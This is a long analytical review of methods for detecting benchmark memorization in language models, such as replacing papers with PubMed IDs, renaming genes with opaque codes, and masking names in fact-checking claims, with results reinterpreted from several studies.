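The paper nevertheless helped o4-mini find the exact code, raising its tertiary precision from 0.238 to 0.420. An answer with the right exact code necessarily has the right direction, so the extra direction errors must come from answers that missed the code. Of those answers, 16% had the wrong direction when o4-mini was given the PMID, compared with 44% when it was given the paper. The text seems to have made o4-mini less likely to fall back on "pathogenic" as a safe default, perhaps because papers contain mixed evidence or results for other variants.

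This may be a general feature of reasoning models on this benchmark. With the paper in the prompt, the three reasoning models that Queen and colleagues tested had primary precisions between 0.743 and 0.780, while the five other models scored between 0.807 and 0.861. The researchers ran the PMID control on only one of the three, so these data don't show whether the other two would also have done better without the text.

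o4-mini scored higher without the paper's text than with it, by more than the standard errors of about 0.025 can easily explain. This is a problem for the logic of the control, in which a score that does not fall when the text is removed is supposed to suggest that the model was ignoring the text and relying on memory. If o4-mini had been ignoring the text, removing it could not have raised the score. At the primary level, the absence of a drop is therefore compatible with a model that used the paper heavily but badly.

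### Why did a random PMID hurt GPT-4o so much?

Replacing the true PMID with a random one lowered GPT-4o's primary precision from 0.841 to 0.462, even though the prompt still named the variant and the disease. If GPT-4o had worked out the direction from its knowledge of the variant, as the researchers suggest for the coarser codes, the wrong PMID should not have mattered much. Precision changed little for the other two models, going from 0.754 to 0.767 for Llama 4 and from 0.876 to 0.851 for o4-mini.

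GPT-4o may have got the direction from the PMID, by connecting the number with either ClinGen's label or the paper's subject. Remembered labels don't fit the results well. A label includes the exact code, so if GPT-4o had recalled enough labels to raise its primary precision by 0.379, its tertiary precision should have risen by a similar amount, but it rose by 0.097. A vaguer memory fits the results better. For example, knowing that a PMID belongs to a paper about mutations in patients with phenylketonuria would suggest "pathogenic" but not a particular code.

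The other possibility is that the random PMID made GPT-4o's answers worse. For instance, GPT-4o may have answered about the unrelated paper or declined to choose a code, which the scoring program would have counted as wrong. Its score of 0.462 is some evidence for this, because the simulated guesser gets 0.524 by picking codes blindly, and a model that has merely lost a useful clue would not normally do worse than blind guessing. Llama 4 and o4-mini scored well above 0.524 with the same kind of prompt, so the variant's name, or a habit of answering "pathogenic", was enough to beat blind guessing.

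In the no-document condition, a score near 0.8 would suggest that the random PMID hurts performance, while a score near 0.46 would suggest that the true PMID helps. Queen and colleagues do not report running this condition.

In the tertiary results, GPT-4o gained 0.097 from the true PMID, which is the largest gain in the experiment and the most likely case of a model recalling a paper from its PMID. But this gain is measured against the same random-PMID run that produced the odd primary score, so it is too large if the random PMIDs misled GPT-4o.

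### Verdicts from before and after the training cutoff

Queen and colleagues also looked for memory by date. A model cannot have memorized a verdict that ClinGen published after the model's training data ended, so memorized labels should show up as higher scores on older verdicts. The researchers used November 2024 as the dividing line for every model. That was the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the latest of the eight. All the models had the full text for this comparison, and these are the tertiary scores of the three in the PMID experiment:

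| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.439 | 0.267 |
| Llama 4 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 0.437 | 0.267 |
| o4-mini | 0.431 | 0.280 | 0.487 | 0.600 |

The researchers call the drop modest. It is also very uncertain, because the published scores and standard errors imply that only 15 of the 205 items came after the cutoff. GPT-4o's precision of 0.267 corresponds to 4 correct answers out of 15, and two more would have eliminated the drop.

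o4-mini's recall went up after the cutoff, from 0.487 to 0.600, while its precision went down. It found the correct code at least once for 9 of the 15 items, but only 21 of its 75 answers were correct. On the older items, when it found the correct code, it gave it in more than four of its five answers on average. Less consistent answers on newer verdicts are what one might expect if memory had been steadying the older ones. They are also what one might expect if the newer items were harder, and a rise in recall is difficult to explain as a loss of memory.

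Tertiary precision hardly dropped for some of the other models. It went from 0.419 to 0.400 for DeepSeek R1, from 0.403 to 0.387 for o3-mini, and from 0.313 to 0.307 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the one model whose cutoff set the dividing date. The results for models with earlier cutoffs are less informative, because their "before" group may also include verdicts they could not have seen.

Based on the primary scores, the 15 newer items seem to differ in kind from the older ones. GPT-4o's primary precision was 0.903 before the cutoff and 0.333 after it, and all eight models fell below 0.524, the chance level for the full set. A lack of memory can't explain scores that low, because a model with the paper in its prompt should do at least about as well as chance even if it doesn't remember the verdict. GPT-4o got the direction right on only 5 of the 15 newer items, but it also got the exact code on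 4 of those 5. Before the cutoff, it got the exact code in fewer than half of the answers where it had the direction right. The newer items may include more benign codes or come from a few panels with unusual rules. Whatever the reason, the difference would make any effect of memory very hard to isolate.

The split also tests for only one kind of contamination, memory of the verdicts. Queen and colleagues divided the items by the date of the panel's verdict, and a panel can cite a paper that is many years old. A model could have trained on the papers behind all 15 newer items without having seen any of the verdicts. A large and reliable drop would have been evidence of remembered verdicts, but the absence of one would not show whether the model remembered the papers.

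### Newer models

All eight models were available by April 2025, and the models that have replaced them may have quite different PMID scores. A newer model might connect more PMIDs with their papers, which would raise T. It might also make better use of the text, which would raise F, so the drop could grow or shrink.

More recent work with ClinGen's data does not settle this. *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* describes a benchmark with two other tasks. In one, a model judges from an abstract whether a paper is likely to report a laboratory test of a variant. In the other, the model extracts the evidence about a given variant from the full paper. Scores on these tasks are not comparable with CGBench's, so updating the PMID results would require rerunning the same 205 items, preferably with a no-document condition added.

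## What an identifier can bring back from memory

In Queen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o chose the right evidence code far less often when given a paper's PubMed ID than when given the paper. Concluding that it remembered little about the papers assumes that a model that remembers a paper will recall it when shown its ID. Research on other kinds of codes suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

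### What a code can cue

An identifier can prompt a model to recall the paper's content, or only a label published next to the identifier, such as the panel verdicts that ClinGen publishes. The identifier may also contain facts, such as the year of publication, that a model can read without remembering anything about the paper. All of these can raise the model's score when it is given the true identifier, but only recalling the content counts as remembering the paper.

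How much a model can infer from a code itself depends on whether the code is opaque or meaningful. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) illustrates the difference with biomedical codes. HP:0001337 stands for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease, and its digits give no hint of that meaning. The gene symbol TP53 is short for "tumor protein p53", so someone who had never seen it could guess part of the name.

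A PMID is opaque apart from its rough date. DOIs range from nearly opaque to quite informative:

| DOI | What a reader can tell from it |
|---|---|
| 10.1145/3703155 | The publisher (the Association for Computing Machinery) |
| 10.1080/13658816.2024.2347306 | The publisher, the journal (13658816 is its serial number, or ISSN) and the year |
| 10.1136/bmjno-2025-001399 | The publisher, the journal (*BMJ Neurology Open*) and the year |

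Models learn these formats. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked the small model gpt-4.1-mini for publications that cite an article on long COVID. One of its five answers came with the DOI 10.1016/j.jns.2024.120123, which has exactly the format of a DOI for a 2024 article in the *Journal of the Neurological Sciences*. None of the five DOIs passed the validity check. A model that can produce such a DOI can presumably also infer from a real one that a paper appeared in a neurology journal in 2024. To keep that inference from affecting T − R, the random DOI has to match the real one in journal as well as publisher and year.

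### How well models know opaque codes

Most of the evidence on opaque codes comes from ontologies, standard vocabularies that give each concept in a field a name and a code. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models the names and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, giving the exact code for 37% of 11,494 disease categories from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, and for 13% of the 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. It was right only about 1% of the time for Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, and for a sample of Wikidata entries. ICD-10 codes are not completely opaque, since the first letter indicates the type of disease, but a model still has to remember the exact code.

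The researchers then searched Google for pages that contained both the name and the code of each concept in ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, and sorted the concepts into 50 groups by number of hits. GPT-4 was generally more accurate on groups with more hits. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly, was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. These correlations compare group averages, so the number of hits is much less reliable for predicting whether a model will get any single code right. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably get more codes right, but they still have to learn an opaque code by seeing it with its name.

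A model may not know the code for a concept even when the concept is very common. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the codes of all 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. A search of PubMed Central returned about 30,900 hits for the average term and about one for the average code. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's own records, and the success rate for those terms was 0.3%.

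A paper's PMID can likewise be more obscure than its finding. Reviews, textbooks and news reports may describe a result without printing the number, so a model trained on them could know the result well without knowing the number. On AssayBench, a benchmark built on published biological screens, Gemini 3 Pro did better on older screens than on new ones. A regression in Genentech's *Memorization analysis* attributes most of that difference to how often other publications had cited the source paper, and little to its date. Highly cited screens may also have clearer results, which would make them easier to predict without memory. But if memory explains the difference, the model learned the results from discussion of the papers, much of which would not have included a PMID.

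### Going from the code to the name

Both of those ontology studies asked for the code given the name. Identifier substitution requires the opposite, since the model gets the code and has to recall what it stands for. Pericharla and colleagues tested both directions. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Vocabulary | Name to code | Code to name |
|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Gene Ontology (parts of the cell) | 35.6% | 18.4% |
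| Protein names and gene symbols | 95.3% | 59.7% |

Going from code to name was harder than the reverse in all three vocabularies, and GPT-4o could hardly do it for the Human Phenotype Ontology. The researchers suggest that this is because the name comes before the code in most biomedical text, and a model trained to predict the next token mainly learns that order. Reference lists usually follow the same order, with the DOI or PMID at the end of each entry. A model might therefore complete a reference with the right DOI but fail to identify the paper when given only the DOI.

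The code-to-name results may understate what models can usefully recall from an identifier, because an answer counted only if it matched the official name exactly. A model that gave "shaking" for the code for tremor would have got no credit. But in identifier substitution, a rough idea of the topic can be enough to answer an easy question, as it may have been for GPT-4o on CGBench.

Pericharla and colleagues also tested whether learning some codes helps a model with others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. For each vocabulary and direction, it saw 200 pairs of names and codes, each in five phrasings, over 20 passes through the data. They then tested it on those pairs and on pairs it had not seen in the fine-tuning:

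| Newly correct after fine-tuning | Pairs in the training set | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology, name to code | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Gene Ontology, name to code | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% |

The model learned most of the Gene Ontology codes it trained on but barely improved on the rest. Training carried over to other pairs only for gene symbols, presumably because the symbols contain hints about the names. After subtracting the pairs that the model had previously got right but now got wrong, the net gain on those other pairs was 2.4 points from name to symbol and 7.9 points from symbol to name.

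If PMIDs behave like the opaque codes, a model has to learn each one separately. It could have learned the numbers of a few famous papers in a benchmark and none of the others, even if it remembers the findings of many more. The Human Phenotype Ontology results also suggest that a code can be hard to learn even with repetition, since the model learned hardly any of the pairs although each appeared about 100 times in fine-tuning. A larger model with full training would probably do better.

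### Direct tests with papers

Models do similarly poorly in direct tests with papers. Boudourides gave gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked for their DOIs along with other details. The model left 38 DOIs blank, and the 12 it supplied were all wrong. Eight did not lead anywhere, and four belonged to other publications. This was a small model with one attempt per publication, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. But if papers are like ontology terms, recalling a DOI from a title should be easier than recalling a title from a DOI.

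In a much larger test, models had to give a paper's title from its DOI. They scored far better, but the scores are hard to interpret as memory. *GIScholarBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 10,865 papers from geographic information science journals. ChatGPT 5.3 gave the right title for more than 80% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right title for 48%, which fell to 28% when the prompt told it to check the title against the abstract. The researchers used the models' public chat websites, where a model may be able to look things up. At least one version of the prompt included the paper's abstract and keywords, and a title counted as correct if it contained 60% of the important words in the real one. A model could sometimes meet that standard by writing a sensible title for the abstract, without using the DOI.

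*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* tested Claude Opus 4.7's recall by giving it each paper's full reference and the claim in question, a richer cue than a code. The model still reported recalling only 14 of 180 papers and got none of their effect sizes right. The prompt told it to report only what it knew and to write "unknown" for anything else. This discourages invented memories, but it may also discourage a model from reporting a vague but correct one.

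Recalling the effect size is also a demanding test. People often remember that a treatment worked but not by how much, and a model may be similar. The prompt also asked for the direction of the effect, which is closer to what a yes-or-no benchmark question requires, but the published results cover only the claims of recall and the effect sizes. The researchers caution that having seen a study could help a model interpret the task or write suitable analysis code, even if it cannot recall the effect size.

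### A task ID that worked

In at least one clear case, a model recalled a great deal from an identifier alone. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. Each task describes a problem in a project's code, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) includes a prompt that gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a task's ID, django__django-11099, and asked for the task's text and its fix.

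Gemini 3 Flash correctly described the problem, which was that the website framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. It also reproduced the fix, a change of a few characters in each of two lines, with the right file and line numbers. Its one-line summary differed slightly from the original, but the changed lines were the same. The ID names the project, but the benchmark has many Django tasks, so the model must have connected the number in the ID with this task.

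The prompts in the other two examples that OpenAI published revealed more. GPT-5.2 received the ID and most of the sentence describing the problem. It produced the two new lines of the real fix but put them before a step that they follow in the original. A good programmer might have written those lines from the hint. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 described the change, and the model named the file and function and quoted a comment from the old code word for word. The comment is much harder to explain as a guess, but the description, rather than the ID, may have led the model to recall it.

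OpenAI found these cases through an automated search. For each task, GPT-5 questioned the three models over up to 15 turns. It had the task's ID, description, correct fix and tests, and could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much specific information about the task each answer contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and the researchers read the examples they published.

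This search is a good way to find out whether such memories exist, but the published examples cannot show how common they are. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, the search allowed up to 22,500 prompts, and OpenAI published three exchanges without any rates. It could have found three good examples whether strong cases made up 1% of the tasks or half of them. An experimenter who replaces a paper with its PMID usually tries one prompt, without revising it to draw out a memory, so even a high success rate in OpenAI's search would not mean that an ordinary identifier test works well.

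OpenAI also ran the same search on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and reports, again without figures, that cases there were much rarer and less serious. This is some evidence that the search detected real memories rather than convincing guesses. A run with wrong or invented task IDs would have tested the role of the ID more directly.

The task ID may have worked so well because copies of the benchmark store it in the same record as the problem and the fix, and people have widely copied and discussed SWE-bench Verified. A PMID often appears in a reference list, far from any account of what the paper found. By the same reasoning, a PMID on ClinGen's pages might be more likely to bring back the panel's label than to bring back the paper, although GPT-4o's scores didn't fit that pattern.

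### How little a low score rules out

Some models can identify a paper without any identifier. *EconCausal* (2025, since updated with newer models) is a benchmark of findings from economics and finance papers. A model reads a short description of a setting and has to predict how one thing affected another, such as whether a policy raised or lowered wages. In a separate test, the researchers gave 68 of these items, without the answers, titles or authors, to 19 models that had no search tools, and asked which paper each item came from.

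Gemini 3.1 Pro got the title, the journal and at least one author right for 78% of the papers. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 59% and GPT-5.2 for 7%. The average was 23% for the 12 closed models and 0.6% for the seven open ones. These papers come from leading journals, so they are probably better known than most. Still, some models can evidently recall a specific paper from a description of its content, and a low score with an identifier would not rule out that kind of memory.

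Models were not consistently more likely to predict an effect correctly when they could name its source. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.12 to 0.14 across the models for which the researchers could calculate it. Citation counts made no detectable difference to accuracy either, unlike in Genentech's analysis. Knowing where a finding comes from may not help much with these questions. The researchers also point out that a model may have absorbed a finding without being able to name its source. The test would then wrongly count the paper as not remembered.

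An identifier test can miss most of what a model remembers. Suppose a model remembers the results of 100 of the 200 papers in a benchmark but can connect only five of them with their PMIDs, and nothing else in the prompt helps it recall the results. With random PMIDs, it gets 66% of the answers right. With the true PMIDs, it gets all five of those papers right instead of about three, which raises its overall score by less than one percentage point. An experimenter would probably conclude that the model had hardly memorized anything, although it remembered the results of half the papers.

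A low true-identifier score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no memory of the papers. A true-identifier score well above the score with a matched random identifier is much better evidence that the model recalls something from the code, though it may be a label and not the paper. Low scores would mean more if the experimenter first checked whether the model knows the codes, for example by showing it each PMID, with no search tool, and asking for the paper's title or at least its topic. If the model recognizes most of the papers but still answers the benchmark's questions badly, the low score suggests that it doesn't remember the results. If it recognizes none of them, the test had little chance of detecting memory.

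### Titles and author lists as cues

When a model hasn't learned a paper's codes, the title or a list of authors may work better. People rarely refer to a paper by its PMID in running text. They write the first author's name and the year, often right before or after the finding. In "Smith and colleagues (2019) found that ...", the cue comes before the result, which suits a model trained to predict what comes next. Authors and year are therefore probably the better cue for papers that people discuss often but whose codes seldom appear, and for older papers, since references to them may never have included a DOI.

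Author names can be ambiguous, because a productive group may publish several papers on the same gene in one year. Adding the full author list and the journal narrows the possibilities, but these details also reveal more about the paper than a PMID does. A well-known laboratory's name may suggest the disease or the method, and a model may have learned that the group usually reports harmful variants. The random version should therefore use author names from another paper on a similar topic, from the same year and journal if possible.

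A title identifies the paper more precisely but may also contain the answer. If the invented ZKD7 paper were titled "ZKD7 Arg212Ter abolishes enzyme activity in patient cells", a model could answer correctly without having seen the paper. A rise in score when the title replaces the PMID could then come from better recall or from reading the title. An experimenter could leave out the result and write "Enzyme activity of ZKD7 Arg212Ter in patient cells", but the changed wording may be a weaker cue for a model that learned the original.

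Finding a random title that works as a control is also harder. A model that cannot interpret PMIDs won't detect that a number belongs to a paper on soil bacteria, but it will detect the mismatch if a question about a human gene comes with a title about soil bacteria. It may then refuse to answer or ignore the title, so the comparison would measure its reaction to the mismatch as well as its memory. One alternative is to give the real titles to a model whose training ended before the papers came out. Its score estimates how well the questions can be answered from the titles alone, if the older model infers answers from titles about as well as the model under test.

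## What the rest of the prompt gives away

When a random identifier replaces the paper, a model can use little except the gene, drug or event in the question, the answer options and any data supplied with the item. A score above chance has to come mostly from those details and what they lead the model to recall.

### Right answers without the right paper

Sometimes the model already knows the fact. BAISBench is a benchmark in which AI agents analyse data from individual cells. One of its questions asks which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a textbook marker for that cell type, so no tendon data is needed. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave 18 BAISBench questions to agents built on three Claude models. The agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83%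 of the time with only the question and a short background text. Removing the background text as well lowered that to 78%, so most of the help came from the question itself.

General knowledge of a subject also helps with items that a model cannot have seen. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict the strength of compounds against viruses, using a dataset released after the models' training cutoffs. Given only the structure of each compound, the models reached a median correlation of 0.37 with the measured values. They knew enough chemistry to do better than chance.

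The answer options can also help a model. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the tendon data, one agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. A model given a random PMID can rule out options in the same way.

A small drop therefore need not mean that the model memorized the paper. Suppose that in the invented test of 200 papers, where always answering "yes" scores 0.60, a model scores 0.85 with the papers, 0.82 with their PMIDs and 0.82 with random PMIDs. Replacing the text with the true PMIDs lowers the score by only 0.03, but random PMIDs do just as well, so the model gets 0.22 of its 0.25 margin over always answering "yes" without the text or the correct PMID. We can't tell from these scores whether it knows the genes, reads the notation in the variants' names, or remembers the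 papers when those names prompt it.

### Data that make the paper redundant

A prompt may also contain data that lead to the same answer as the paper. If the ZKD7 item included a table of enzyme measurements, deleting the paper would hardly change a model's answer, even if the model had never encountered the gene.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, provide a real case. They collected prediction tasks from papers that had introduced new deep-learning methods, such as predicting how well a compound dissolves. Claude Opus 5 then had to write a program for each task, usually a simpler one than the published method. The researchers scored the program by how much of the published method's lead over a trivial predictor it recovered:

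strength = (program's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

Suppose a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, scores 0.50, the published method scores 0.80 and Claude's program scores 0.77. The strength is then 0.27/0.30, or 0.90.

For nine of the tasks, they varied what Claude received. It always got the names of the data columns and of the metric.

| Paper text | Data | Median strength |
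|---|---|---|
| Full paper | All training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract | All training data | 0.83 |
| None | All training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract | Half of the training rows | 0.80 |
| Abstract | A tenth of the training rows | 0.62 |
| Abstract | No training data, only the inputs for the test rows | 0.17 |
| Abstract | Only the identifiers of the test rows | 0.00 |
| None | Only the identifiers of the test rows | 0.00 |

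Removing the paper lowered the median by about 0.05, a drop that was not statistically significant. The median task-by-task loss was only 0.012 when Claude had no paper text at all. Nine tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the contrast with the training data is large.

Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have seen the papers or the datasets in training. Given only the abstract and the row identifiers, though, its programs typically did no better than the trivial predictor, so it was not recalling the answers for individual rows. It could still have remembered which methods work well on such data. The table can't rule that out, because a good method is no use without data to apply it to. But a simpler explanation for the top three rows than memorization is that the programs' training data contained nearly everything they needed.

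Redundancy depends on the task. In one of the nine tasks, Claude had to predict finger forces from nerve signals, and its median strength was 0.15 even with the full paper. In the main experiment, the documentation for the same task specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and the median was 1.01. The missing instruction probably explains most of the difference, though the documentation for most tasks also included the score to beat.

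### Replacing the names with codes

Renaming is the complement of identifier substitution. The experimenter keeps the evidence in the prompt and replaces the names that could trigger recall of what the model learned in training.

Zhang and Li did this for ten BAISBench questions about genes. They used a fixed random permutation to replace every gene symbol with an opaque code, such as G21386, consistently across the data, the question, the options and the background. They also deleted columns, such as database identifiers, that an agent could have used to work out the original names. They then recalculated the statistic that determines the right answer to each question, and it supported the same option as before in all ten.

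These are the Claude agents' scores on the ten questions:

| | With the data | Without the data |
|---|---|---|
| Real gene names | 94% | 87% |
| Codes | 91% | 27% |

Removing the data lowered scores by 7 points when the genes had their real names and by 64 points when they had codes. The data were almost equally informative in both cases, so the 7-point drop greatly understated how much they could contribute. The agents also followed the data less often when they saw real names. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different option, the agents chose it in 58% of runs with real names and 93% with codes.

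The three models were not all guessing, even though the 27% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Opus 5.5 scored 40%, Sonnet 5 scored 37% and Haiku 4.5 scored only 3%, far below chance. Haiku may often have declined to answer.

Even after the renaming, the three Claude models and two GPT models got one question right in 80% of their combined runs without the data. The background text described the study well enough for the models to recognize it, as happened with some papers in EconCausal. They recalled its finding that genes linked to age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, are active in Müller glia, a type of cell in the retina. Excluding that question lowers the Claude agents' score without data from 27% to 22%.

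The agents could also answer by elimination when codes replaced the gene names. When Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene from the data, the agents checked the other three codes, found that none fitted and picked the missing one. They still earned 52% of the credit, compared with 79% when the genes had their real names.

### Hiding more of the prompt in stages

Busch and colleagues hid information from the models step by step, which helps show what kind of knowledge the models were using. The models predicted a property of a molecule from 1,000 examples in the prompt. Each example paired a molecule's structure, written as a string of characters in SMILES notation, with its value for that property. The researchers hid the property's name, then reversed the order of the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They also swapped every character in the structures for another, which kept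 each structure's pattern but made it unfamiliar.

The table gives the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiplied by 100. Lipophilicity is how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, and atomization energy is the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms.

| Property called | Values | Structures | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
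| Its real name | Original | Original | 96 | 72 | 68 |
| Its real name | Rescaled | Original | 96 | 57 | 71 |
| "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 96 | 65 | 66 |
| "Molecular property" | Rescaled | Original | 96 | 53 | 75 |
| "Sample property" | Original | Recoded | 93 | 42 | 65 |
| "Sample property" | Rescaled | Recoded | 93 | 35 | 71 |

Hiding everything halved the correlation for lipophilicity but hardly changed it for solubility. Gemini did know about solubility, since it scored 89 with no examples, though on a larger set of test molecules. It scored 93 with the examples alone and 96 with both. Removing either its knowledge or the examples lowers the score by at most 7 points because the other can replace it. A paper and a model's memory of it could replace each other in the same way.

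Neither source was enough for lipophilicity, where Gemini scored 47 from knowledge alone and 35 from the examples alone. A statistical model that only counted the characters in each structure reached 89 for solubility but 40 for lipophilicity, so lipophilicity is probably harder to learn from examples.

The drop for lipophilicity does not seem to come from memorized values. Without examples, the nine models' answers matched the first three digits of the true value only 0.33% of the time. When they got the first digit right, they also got the second right 11.6% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. Busch and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly using general knowledge of chemistry, though they can't rule out approximate recall. A large drop after renaming therefore doesn't prove that a model memorized the benchmark.

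Hiding information can even improve a model's predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomization energy rose from 6 with everything visible to 44 with everything hidden. The researchers suggest that incorrect prior knowledge about the property had been interfering with the examples. But the scale of the numbers may explain much of the gain. The original values lie roughly between −500 and −2,500, and the correlation had already risen by 37 points when the values were rescaled but the structures were still readable.

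The researchers also checked whether their method blocks recall of values that models certainly know, a precaution other renaming studies could copy. They used 45 boiling points from Wikipedia and again measured how often the second digit was right when the first was. With everything visible, it was right 87% of the time. Hiding only the property's name lowered that to 83%, presumably because the models could tell from the example values that these were boiling points. Rescaling the values as well lowered it to 27%, and recoding the structures brought it to 13%, about chance. Replacing "ZKD7" with "gene A" might similarly achieve little if the prompt still described the disease and the patients in detail.

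Renaming is a less informative test when the names are the only evidence in the prompt. In *GenoMorph* (2026), Halder, Ghosh and colleagues asked models which disease a genetic variant causes. When they replaced the names of genes and other molecules with codes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 13% and Gemini's from 70% to 9%. Both models had only the text of the question, not the DNA sequence, so without the names they had almost nothing to reason from. Their scores would have fallen sharply whether they had memorized the benchmark or just knew a lot about genes.

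The researchers' own system, which also received the DNA sequence, fell only from 97.6% to 94.8%. They take this as evidence that it reasons from the sequence. But each gene had the same code in the training and test data, so the system could have learned "gene_1" as a new name for BRCA1. A text-only model trained on the benchmark still got 49% right with the codes, far more than GPT-4o or Gemini, which suggests that it had learned some of the codes this way. Using new codes in the test data would have prevented this.

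### Separating lost information from lost memory

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that names carry information, so a model with no memory of a paper could still do worse without them. For example, replacing "Arg212Ter" with "variant 1" removes the clue in "Ter". Zhang and Li had to leave out a question that referred to its gene only as "the rod opsin gene", because no one could have found that gene in data full of codes.

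One solution is to choose new names that mean the same as the old ones. In *MetaHarmonizer* (2026), Li, Dhal and colleagues tested models on matching the column names in cancer datasets to 736 standard field names from a public data dictionary, then renamed all 736 fields in this way. The accuracy of five language models fell by between 12.1 and 23.6 points. They also tested a matching program that does not call a language model when it runs, and its accuracy changed by no more than 3 points, so the new names apparently kept most of the information needed for the task. The comparison is imperfect because the program matches names by similarity, and wording that would confuse a language model may not affect it. But three of the five models could reproduce 80% to 100% of the original field names without seeing the list, which is more direct evidence that they had learned them.

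This solution doesn't work for people, places and events, which rarely have another name that preserves the meaning and hides the identity. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, instead try to measure how much information is lost when names are replaced, using a model trained too early to have seen the answers. They used 2,554 public claims, of which fact-checkers had judged 819 true and 1,735 false. Models had to label each claim "True" or "False" without any evidence, first in its original wording and then with placeholders for names, places, dates and similar details. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person, because the software mistook the disease for a person. Qwen3-14B went from complete confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was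 false.

For comparison, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. That text could not include how those events turned out, so any drop in the model's score should come only from the lost information. If Qwen3-14B's score drops further, the extra drop should be due to memory.

The main measure is recall on the true claims:

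| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 0.421 | 0.394 |
| Names hidden | 0.131 | 0.686 |
| Drop (from unrounded scores) | 0.291 | −0.292 |

GPT-2-XL's recall went up when the names disappeared, so its drop is negative. Subtracting it from Qwen3-14B's gives

0.291 − (−0.292) ≈ 0.58

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.533 to 0.630. This can't be the amount of recall that Qwen3-14B owed to memory. It is twice the model's actual drop, and more than the 0.421 that the model had to begin with.

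The subtraction assumes that without memory, Qwen3-14B would have changed in the same way as GPT-2-XL, so that its recall would have risen to about 0.71. There is little reason to believe this, because removing the names just made GPT-2-XL more likely to answer "True", whatever the claim. The average probability it gave to "True" rose by 0.087 for true claims and by 0.096 for false ones, so it did not get better at recognizing true claims.

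Lu and Setiawan therefore also compare the changes for true and false claims. If a model merely becomes more or less inclined to answer "True", both should change by about the same amount, and the difference should be close to zero:

| Fall in the probability of "True" | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.279 | 0.089 | 0.190 |
| phi-4 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
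| GPT-2-XL | −0.087 | −0.096 | 0.009 |

Phi-4 is a second recent model, from a different developer. Subtracting GPT-2-XL's difference from Qwen3-14B's leaves 0.181. This is on a different scale from recall, but Qwen3-14B's recall figures give a similar result. With the names, it labelled 42% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones "True", a gap of 27 points. Without them, the figures were 13% and 6%, a gap of 7 points. Hiding the names reduced its ability to tell true claims from false ones by about 20 points, and the rest of the 58 came from changes in how readily the two models answered "True".

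Even the corrected figure needs a comparable control, and GPT-2-XL is a poor one. It is a much smaller and older model, and its accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, below the 0.679 it would have reached by always answering "False". That accuracy implies it labelled about 29% of the false claims "True", compared with 39% of the true ones. It could barely tell true claims from false ones even with the names, so removing the names could not make it much worse at doing so. A stronger model with no memory of the events might have lost much more than 0.009.

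One of Lu and Setiawan's examples illustrates this. Qwen3-14B confidently accepted the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected it when the names were removed. West had announced in 2015 that he would run in 2020, so a capable model trained only on text from before 2018 could have used his name to judge the claim plausible, without remembering the election. The 0.181 is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how much the names helped by triggering recall of the outcomes. The result still suggests that memory is part of the explanation, especially since phi-4 shows the same pattern, but it doesn't establish how large that part is.

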